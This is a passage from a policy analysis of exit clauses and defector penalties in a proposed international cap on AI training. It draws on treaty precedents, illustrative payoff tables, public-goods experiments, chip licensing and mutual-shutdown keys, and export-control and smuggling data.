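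Under Article 20 of the Mine Ban Convention, Ukraine's withdrawal could not have taken effect until the end of the war. In July 2025, Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation. The convention has no provision for suspension, and several parties objected that Ukraine had no right to suspend it. The ban was already under strain because the United States had announced in November 2024 that it would send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, which parties may not acquire.

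The general law of treaties gives Ukraine little help. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention applies to a breach by another party, and Russia is not a party to the Ottawa Convention. Article 62 allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. A full-scale invasion is certainly a radical change, but Article 20 of the Ottawa Convention shows that the drafters had thought about war. Ukraine also continued to treat the convention as binding for more than three years after the invasion, so it may have lost the right to rely on Article 62.

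The restriction therefore failed in the situation it was written for. Helfer warned in 2005 that overly strict exit terms may lead to widespread violations if compliance becomes more burdensome than expected. Defenders of the clause can answer that Ukraine is still legally bound, that most parties still consider its mines unlawful, and that it may feel more pressure to clear them after the war. These effects have some value in the case of mines because people can dig them up later.

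Many people would also find it hard to blame Ukraine, which was fighting for its survival against an enemy that freely used the weapon the convention prohibited. A party to a training cap might see itself in the same position if a hostile state outside the agreement were about to finish a much more powerful model. If a clause kept the party in the agreement until the danger had passed, it would probably ignore that clause first.

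### Four months' notice or twelve

Finke's paper on AI limits, which recommends four months' notice, deals with this danger from outside. It surveys how eight treaties or groups of treaties end. None specifies how the parties would determine that the treaty had achieved its purpose. Their provisions mostly cover states that want to leave early. The table compares some of these treaties with the Ottawa Convention and the two AI proposals.

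| Agreement | Notice | Other limits on leaving | Use of the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Could not end before December 1936 | Japan's notice ended it |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | Extraordinary events | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Six months | Extraordinary events | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Three months | Extraordinary events | None |
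| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Extraordinary events; no exit during war | None |
| Ottawa Convention | Six months | Full explanation; no exit during war | Five states |
| Paris Agreement | One year | None in the first three years | United States, twice |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | Extraordinary events; departing state gives up large clusters | Not in force |
| Finke's proposal | Four months | Extraordinary events | Not in force |

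Finke proposes that the whole agreement end after five years. During that time, a new organization would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

A fixed term answers some of the objections to exit clauses. Governments would accept a cap more easily if it had an end date, and no government would need to leave first because the cap would end for everyone on the same day. But Finke concedes that developers who expected the agreement to lapse would spend the last months preparing for a race. They could all stockpile chips and plan their largest runs for the day after it ended, and companies would know when to lobby their governments against renewal.

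The four-month notice period matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so a party that gave notice when a non-member began building would be free to train by the time the non-member was ready. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, and that non-members are well behind but could still develop frontier AI. Basing the notice period on the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site would have given 12 months, the same as in the MIRI draft. Of the 86 agreements for which Koremenos and Nau had notice periods, about 28% require four months or less.

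By this reasoning, four months is closer to an upper limit than a safe estimate. If the parties took two months to detect the construction, they would still be bound for two months after the outsider started training. The estimate also depends on the cap. A run at the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP would need only a few hundred chips, so the outsider might not have to build anything, and Finke's method would allow almost no notice period. Finke acknowledges that construction times would be shorter if the agreement restricted small data centres.

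Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. In support, the paper cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the nuclear and anti-missile treaties. The naval treaty is a weak precedent for omitting the clause, because it let any party end the whole treaty on two years' notice without giving a reason, and Japan did so. It is better evidence for requiring a long waiting period before withdrawal.

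Leaving out the clause could also strengthen a party's claim to leave under Article 62. Finke suggests that an outsider's unexpected progress is one of the likelier grounds for using that article. If the parties had omitted an exit clause because they thought no outsider could catch up, they could argue that they had not foreseen this progress and that the absence of such progress was an essential basis of their consent. They would then have a better claim to leave than Ukraine had. Drafters could preserve this argument by recording the assumption in the preamble.

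Finke worries mainly that an outsider will overtake a party still bound by the agreement. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues worry more about the party that leaves, which would take its chips, its researchers and perhaps its stolen secrets into a race. Their 12-month withdrawal period is meant to give the other parties time to disable its hardware and, if necessary, stop it by force. They also expect the coalition to control most of the world's AI chips and to act directly against any outsider that tried to build superintelligence. Finke assumes that the parties cannot halt one another's AI development and comply mainly to protect their reputations. If that is right, a strict exit clause would mostly lead to violations.

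The two proposals also differ on whether a lead is worth having. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence more than its own would want to be free to race. MIRI's researchers think superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, so a party that left to stay ahead would gain nothing. A government that accepted this would have little reason to want a quick exit, though its view might change after an election.

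An agreement could combine the two periods by requiring 12 months' notice normally and much less if the technical body confirmed that an outsider had begun a project above the cap. A party facing a real threat from outside would then be less likely to do what Ukraine did, while one that had merely changed its mind would still have to wait. The confirmation would be the weak point, because a government that wanted to leave quickly would have reason to exaggerate what an outsider was doing, and in the MIRI draft either the United States or China could veto the technical body's decision. Drafters would have to give the decision to people whom neither country could overrule, and even then the evidence would often come from American or Chinese intelligence services.

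## Withholding chips and compute from a defector

A government considering cheating on an AI agreement or leaving it will weigh what it would gain against what the other members could take away. They could stop supplying it with new chips or chipmaking machines, block its access to data centres abroad, cut it off from shared AI models, or exclude its scientists from joint research. How much this would hurt depends on what the state already has and what it can make itself or buy elsewhere.

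### What the members could take away

Chips are the obvious thing to withhold because so few companies can make the best ones. O'Keefe (2024) wrote in *Chips for Peace* that Taiwan's TSMC made 90% of advanced AI chips, and that only ASML, in the Netherlands, made the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to make them. The governments that host such companies could halt deliveries within days, but the defector would keep the chips it already had. Denying it chipmaking machines would work more slowly and would matter only to states with advanced chip factories. Withholding spare parts and servicing could also affect machines already sold.

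Cloud access is much easier to take back than chips, because a company that rents computing power from a data centre abroad has no hardware to keep when the owner closes its account. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals under which cloud companies would check who their customers are and refuse those without a licence for large training runs. An agreement could extend that refusal to every customer from a suspended state, although some would try to rent through a front company in another country.

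Whether members can take back a shared model depends on how they shared it. If they gave a defector the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, the defector can keep and copy them. If the defector used the model only through another member's servers, the owner can cut off its access. Members can take back joint research only in part. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would let only an international laboratory train models above a threshold such as 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP. Excluding a defector would deny it the laboratory's later results, but the defector's scientists would remember what they had already learned.

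O'Keefe warns that a badly designed programme could let a state defect and "still walk away with shared assets". Among the benefits suggested in *Chips for Peace*, a supplier can stop providing subsidized use of finished models and reserved capacity for running them, because these are services. Cash and the training of local experts are much harder to recover.

### An illustrative payoff example

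This example uses invented numbers to compare suspension with expulsion. Suppose that, in each period, shared compute is worth 4 units to a member and the other members' restraint is worth 6. The member loses 5 through its own restraint, because it gives up models it would have liked to train.

| Situation | Shared compute | Others' restraint | Cost of own restraint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
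| Member that complies | 4 | 6 | −5 | 5 |
| Suspended, still held to its duties | 0 | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| Suspended, ignores its duties | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Expelled, others stay restrained | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Expelled, agreement collapses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Expulsion raises the defector's total from 5 to 6. The defector loses the compute, but it no longer has to restrain itself and still benefits from the safety that the others provide. It would fear expulsion only if it saw more than a one-in-six chance that the agreement would then collapse, because that risk would bring its expected total below 5. But the other members would also lose the safety they give one another if the agreement collapsed, so they would have good reason to carry on without the defector.

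Expulsion punishes a state only if the benefits it loses are worth more than what it gains by ending its own restraint. If shared compute were worth 7 instead of 4, a member would get 8 and an expelled state would still get 6. With the original value of 4, each member would do better by leaving as long as the others stayed, so the agreement would probably not last unless something else, such as sanctions or concern for reputation, kept members in. A government that shared the fears of MIRI's researchers would not see its own restraint as a loss.

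Suspension looks much more effective, since it reduces the state's total from 5 to 1, but only while the state still observes the cap. If it starts training again, its total rises to 6, the same as if the council had expelled it. Suspension even makes this more tempting, because a suspended state gains 5 by training again, while a member in good standing would gain only 1 by leaving. The council should therefore suspend a state only if it can also enforce the state's duties, for example by keeping inspectors in its data centres or threatening sanctions that would reduce its total by more than 5 per period.

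The suspension also has to last long enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. Suppose a secret training run brings a one-time gain of 10 and inspectors have an 80% chance of catching it. A suspended state that is still held to its duties loses 4 per period, so the expected loss is 3.2 per period. The expected loss is 9.6 over three periods, which is less than the gain, but 12.8 over four, which should deter the state.

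These sums ignore discounting, or giving later losses less weight than immediate ones. A government that valued each period at four fifths of the one before would put the loss from four periods at about 9.4, so it would still cheat. The gain may also last more than one period, because a useful model could keep its value for several years.

### Votes to expel in the laboratory

Economists have tested the threat of expulsion on small groups playing for money. In each round of the usual game, players decide how much of their money to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and shares it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each player does better by keeping their money.

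In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005), 128 students at Brown University played a public goods game in groups of 16. In each of 15 rounds, each student received ten experimental dollars and chose how much to put in a common pot. Every dollar in the pot paid 20 cents to each member of the group, so each student would earn 32 dollars a round if everyone contributed everything, and ten if no one contributed. Four groups first played without expulsion, and their contributions fell from 67% of their money in the first round to 8% in the last.

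The same four groups then played again with a vote after every round except the last. If at least half the members voted against a player, that player had to leave, and everyone who had voted for this paid a small fee. Contributions started at 83% and rose to nearly 98% by the twelfth round. Four other groups played twice with expulsion, and in several rounds of their second game, every remaining player contributed everything.

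The groups seldom had to carry out the threat, expelling on average fewer than three of their 16 members. Players who received a few votes usually responded by contributing more. But contributions fell sharply in the final round, when nobody could be expelled any more. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suspect that relying on the threat had kept the players from learning to trust one another. An AI agreement with a fixed end date might have the same problem in its last months, when a suspended member would lose little.

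The expelled players moved to a second group, where they received only five dollars a round and could no longer share in the first group's pot. Most of them soon stopped contributing, so they earned about five dollars a round, compared with 24 dollars for each member of a fully cooperating group of 12.

A training cap would not allow the group to do this. Suppose an expelled player had kept the full ten dollars and still received 20 cents for every dollar the other 15 contributed. If those 15 contributed everything, the expelled player would have earned 40 dollars a round, compared with 32 as a cooperating member, so players would have wanted to be expelled. Cinyabuguma and colleagues point out that expulsion cannot work for public goods such as national defence and clean air.

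Groups in a second experiment were closer in size to a treaty among the main AI powers. Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005), in *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, put 96 students in Bonn into groups of six, which played ten rounds with expulsion and ten without. Expelled players kept their ten tokens a round but got nothing from the pot, while each member of a fully cooperating group of six would earn 36. After the first rounds, the remaining players contributed more than 80% of their tokens. The average was still about 70% when expelled players were counted as contributing nothing, well above the level without expulsion.

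These smaller groups expelled players much more often, removing 33 of the 96. Each removal reduced what the group could earn, but average earnings still rose. An AI agreement could hardly work after expelling a third of its members if those expelled included states able to build what it prohibited.

The frequency of votes may also matter. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* reports a version in which players could vote to expel only once, after the fifth of 15 rounds. In one design they also voted after the tenth round on whether to punish those who remained, and the prospect of this second vote raised contributions. A council that could suspend a member at any time would presumably keep up more pressure than one that could do so only at a conference every few years.

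Solda and Villeval's *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma* (2020) studied something closer to suspension. Groups of four played 20 rounds of a similar game, in which players decided how much to take from a shared account. Two votes were enough to exclude a player, who received a low fixed payment while away and then returned automatically. Exclusion always lasted one round in some groups and three in others, and in the rest the members voted on its length.

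Longer exclusions made players cooperate more after they returned, but mainly when the experimenters had fixed the length. When the other players could choose between a short and a long exclusion, players returning from a long one were more likely to retaliate, and those returning from a short one were more forgiving. This is a reason for the treaty to set the length of each suspension, so that a suspended government has less cause to blame the states that voted against it. However, the players had little at stake and could see exactly what everyone had taken, while members of an AI agreement could not see everything the others did.

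### Getting the suppliers to act together

In these experiments the organizers carried out each expulsion, so no player could secretly keep paying someone the group had removed. Withholding chips from a defector would instead require suppliers to cooperate. If they all stop selling to the defector, each loses some sales, but the penalty may work. But if one supplier expects the others to keep selling, it would expect to lose sales by stopping without cutting off the defector's supply.

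Economists call this a coordination game, meaning that each player's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, analysed a similar choice for climate change and concluded that if countries decide separately whether to make trade conditional on climate action, the best they can hope for is a coordination game, with no guarantee of a good outcome. Barrett and Dannenberg (2018), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, cite a model by the economist William Nordhaus in which trade penalties could produce full cooperation, partial cooperation or no improvement, depending on the size of the tariff and the damage done by emissions. The equivalent factors for AI would be how badly a state needed foreign chips and how much it wanted the forbidden model.

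The certification plan mentioned earlier is meant to take this choice away from suppliers. As Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) describe it in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, certified states would stop exporting AI chips to uncertified states and refuse goods whose supply chains included AI from those states. Each state might have to write these restrictions into its own law before certification, so states that wanted to avoid the penalty would have to organize to change the rules.

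Aviation already works partly this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other governments meet the standards of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. If a government doesn't, the FAA can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. Neither country has to wait for ICAO's members to vote on a penalty.

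Certification could also increase a defector's losses, because a state with a large AI industry would lose not only chips but also export markets, as outsiders did under the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. In the payoff example, this could raise the value of membership above the 5 units that a state gives up through restraint. But customs officers would struggle to tell which goods involved AI from an uncertified state. Trager and colleagues also admit that if one key market left, others could drop the restrictions too, and the whole arrangement might not survive.

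A more serious gap, for an agreement meant to stop superintelligence, is that the plan covers only civilian AI and leaves out systems built under a government's direct authority for its military or intelligence services. A state that regulated its companies well could keep its certificate while its army trained a forbidden model. Trager and colleagues chose this limit because they thought civilian rules would be easier to agree on and the serious risks would appear first in the private sector. They may be right about early risks, but the limit leaves out the secret state project that the parties to a training cap would fear most.

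### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe's proposal relies more openly on expulsion. The United States and its democratic allies would form a group whose members regulated their own advanced AI, shared its benefits with poorer members, and cooperated to keep high-risk models from non-members. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and thereby losing access to advanced AI hardware and software.

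Expulsion is less likely to reward a defector here than under a simple training cap, because the group would exist partly to restrict outsiders. An expelled state would face export controls on chips, cloud services and model weights. It would be legally free to train a dangerous model but would lose access to much of the equipment it needed, unless it had already stockpiled enough.

O'Keefe writes that the plan works best if private companies do most of the advanced development and governments can be trusted to regulate them in good faith. If a government wanted the model for its own security, it might regulate the company leniently or take over the project. The plan would also be hard to use against the United States, whose companies design the leading chips and own the largest cloud services, although other countries have some leverage through TSMC and ASML.

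China is the other difficulty. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join, but says that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the group unless China was a member. But once China had its own chips, it would have much less to lose from expulsion.

### Licences that expire and keys that others hold

Members could limit a defector's use of chips it already has by making the chips depend on a digital licence. The agreement's technical body would sign each licence with a key it controlled, and the licence would cover a set number of operations. Once a chip had used them up, it would slow down or stop until it received another licence. The technical body could therefore suspend a member's compute by issuing no more licences.

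The permits would have to be short. On the assumptions used earlier, one chip performs about 10^21 useful operations in a month, so 10,000 chips given month-long permits on the same day could together perform 10^25 operations before the permits expired. That is ten times the cap in the MIRI draft. To keep that cluster below the cap by licensing alone, the permits could last no more than about three days. With permits this short, governments would be right to worry that a failure in the licensing system could quickly stop ordinary services such as hospital software.

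A determined government might also find a way around the lock, since it would have the chips in its own buildings and engineers who could take them apart. O'Keefe notes that nobody yet knows how well such mechanisms would resist an opponent with large resources. Scholefield and colleagues write that the mechanisms need further research, and that members might have to modify or retire chips already in use. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips while the coalition developed tamper-resistant controls to replace some of the inspections.

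Mutual shutdown would apply the same idea to whole data centres. Finke describes parties holding keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any party could stop another's development by withholding its key. This would suit the United States and China better than a licence controlled by one supplier, because each would have the same power over the other.

It would also let one side retaliate without lifting the restraint on training. Under the law of treaties, a party that responds to a breach by suspending a training cap frees both sides to train. If China withheld its key and the United States did the same in return, the data centres on both sides would stop. Both countries would lose useful services, but neither would be training a more powerful model, at least in the data centres covered by the keys.

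But mutual shutdown would let one government disrupt another's economy because of a false alarm or an unrelated quarrel. It also wouldn't stop a hidden data centre that had no foreign key. Finke hopes that such infrastructure will exist one day but assumes that it does not, which leaves reputation as the main reason to comply. Reputation is a weak restraint on a government that thinks a forbidden model would let it stop caring what others think of it.

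### Stockpiles, smuggling and better algorithms

Until members can switch off chips remotely, a defector can prepare for a cut-off by buying early. Suppose the state in the payoff example has stored enough chips to replace two periods of shared compute. A four-period suspension would then hurt it for only two periods, and the expected loss would fall from 12.8 to 6.4, which is less than the 10 it gained by cheating. The suspension would have to last six periods to restore the original penalty. A council could limit stockpiling by matching deliveries to each member's declared needs and asking what happened to the last shipment before sending another.

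Smuggling weakens the penalty further. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, warned that removing most US controls on chip exports to countries other than China would allow large-scale smuggling to continue. Smugglers can buy chips legally in a country without strict controls and then send them on. In December 2025, the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. At the price Scher and colleagues give for an H100, that amount would buy about 5,000 chips, which could reach the MIRI cap in less than six days on the earlier assumptions.

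Suppliers can make smuggling harder by limiting sales to third countries, but this also affects states that have done nothing wrong. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a system that capped chip exports to many countries, partly to keep chips from reaching China. Turkel reports in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* that industry groups and some security analysts called the system unenforceable. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. The Carnegie Endowment favoured keeping some kind of tiered system but recommended better terms for partners such as India, Israel and Poland.

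Better algorithms reduce the value of a chip ban even if no chips get through. Suppose the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves each year. After three years, a defector that received no new chips and lost a tenth of its old ones to breakdowns each year could train a model that would once have needed almost six times the computing power it started with. Scher and colleagues propose restricting both chips and research on such improvements. A defector would presumably ignore the research restrictions at home, but if other countries stopped publishing new methods, it would have to discover more of them itself.

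### Chinese chips and the wish for independence

Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, so China has had several years to prepare for a cut-off. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official responsible for export controls, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia sells millions a year. Huawei has since announced plans to release new AI chips every year until 2028, so its output may well have grown.

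Even 200,000 chips would be far more than China needed to break a strict cap. If each was only a third as fast as the chips in the earlier examples, they would pass 10^24 operations in less than 11 hours. A run of 10^27 operations would take more than 14 months, compared with less than five months on the same number of the faster chips. Withholding foreign chips could therefore slow China in a race to train the largest models, but it could not keep China below the MIRI cap. A looser cap would be easier to enforce by controlling chips, but it would also allow more dangerous models.

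Chinese officials have also shown that they distrust chips that foreigners might be able to control. In July 2025, after American lawmakers called for tracking technology in exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches, but Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20. It would be much harder to persuade Beijing to accept chips that did contain a kill switch, unless Washington accepted the same control over its own chips.

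Friendly countries also want compute that nobody else can switch off. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the US government to offer other countries useful AI applications so that they would feel less need for their own frontier compute. The Carnegie Endowment suggested using chips as leverage in deals with undecided states. Both ideas make sense for a supplier that wants influence, but a buyer that sees chips described as leverage has good reason to look for another supplier or build its own industry. Each threat to withhold chips gives other buyers the same reason.

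An agreement could make dependence easier to accept by spreading the shared data centres over several countries and allowing a cut-off only after independent inspectors had found a breach. It could also let members keep small clusters without any remote control. Sixteen H100 chips, the most the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored sites, would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. A hospital or university could run useful models on such a cluster even if its government were suspended or expelled. Inspectors would still have to make sure that a government did not secretly connect hundreds of these clusters, and the more chips a state could count on keeping, the fewer the council could withhold.
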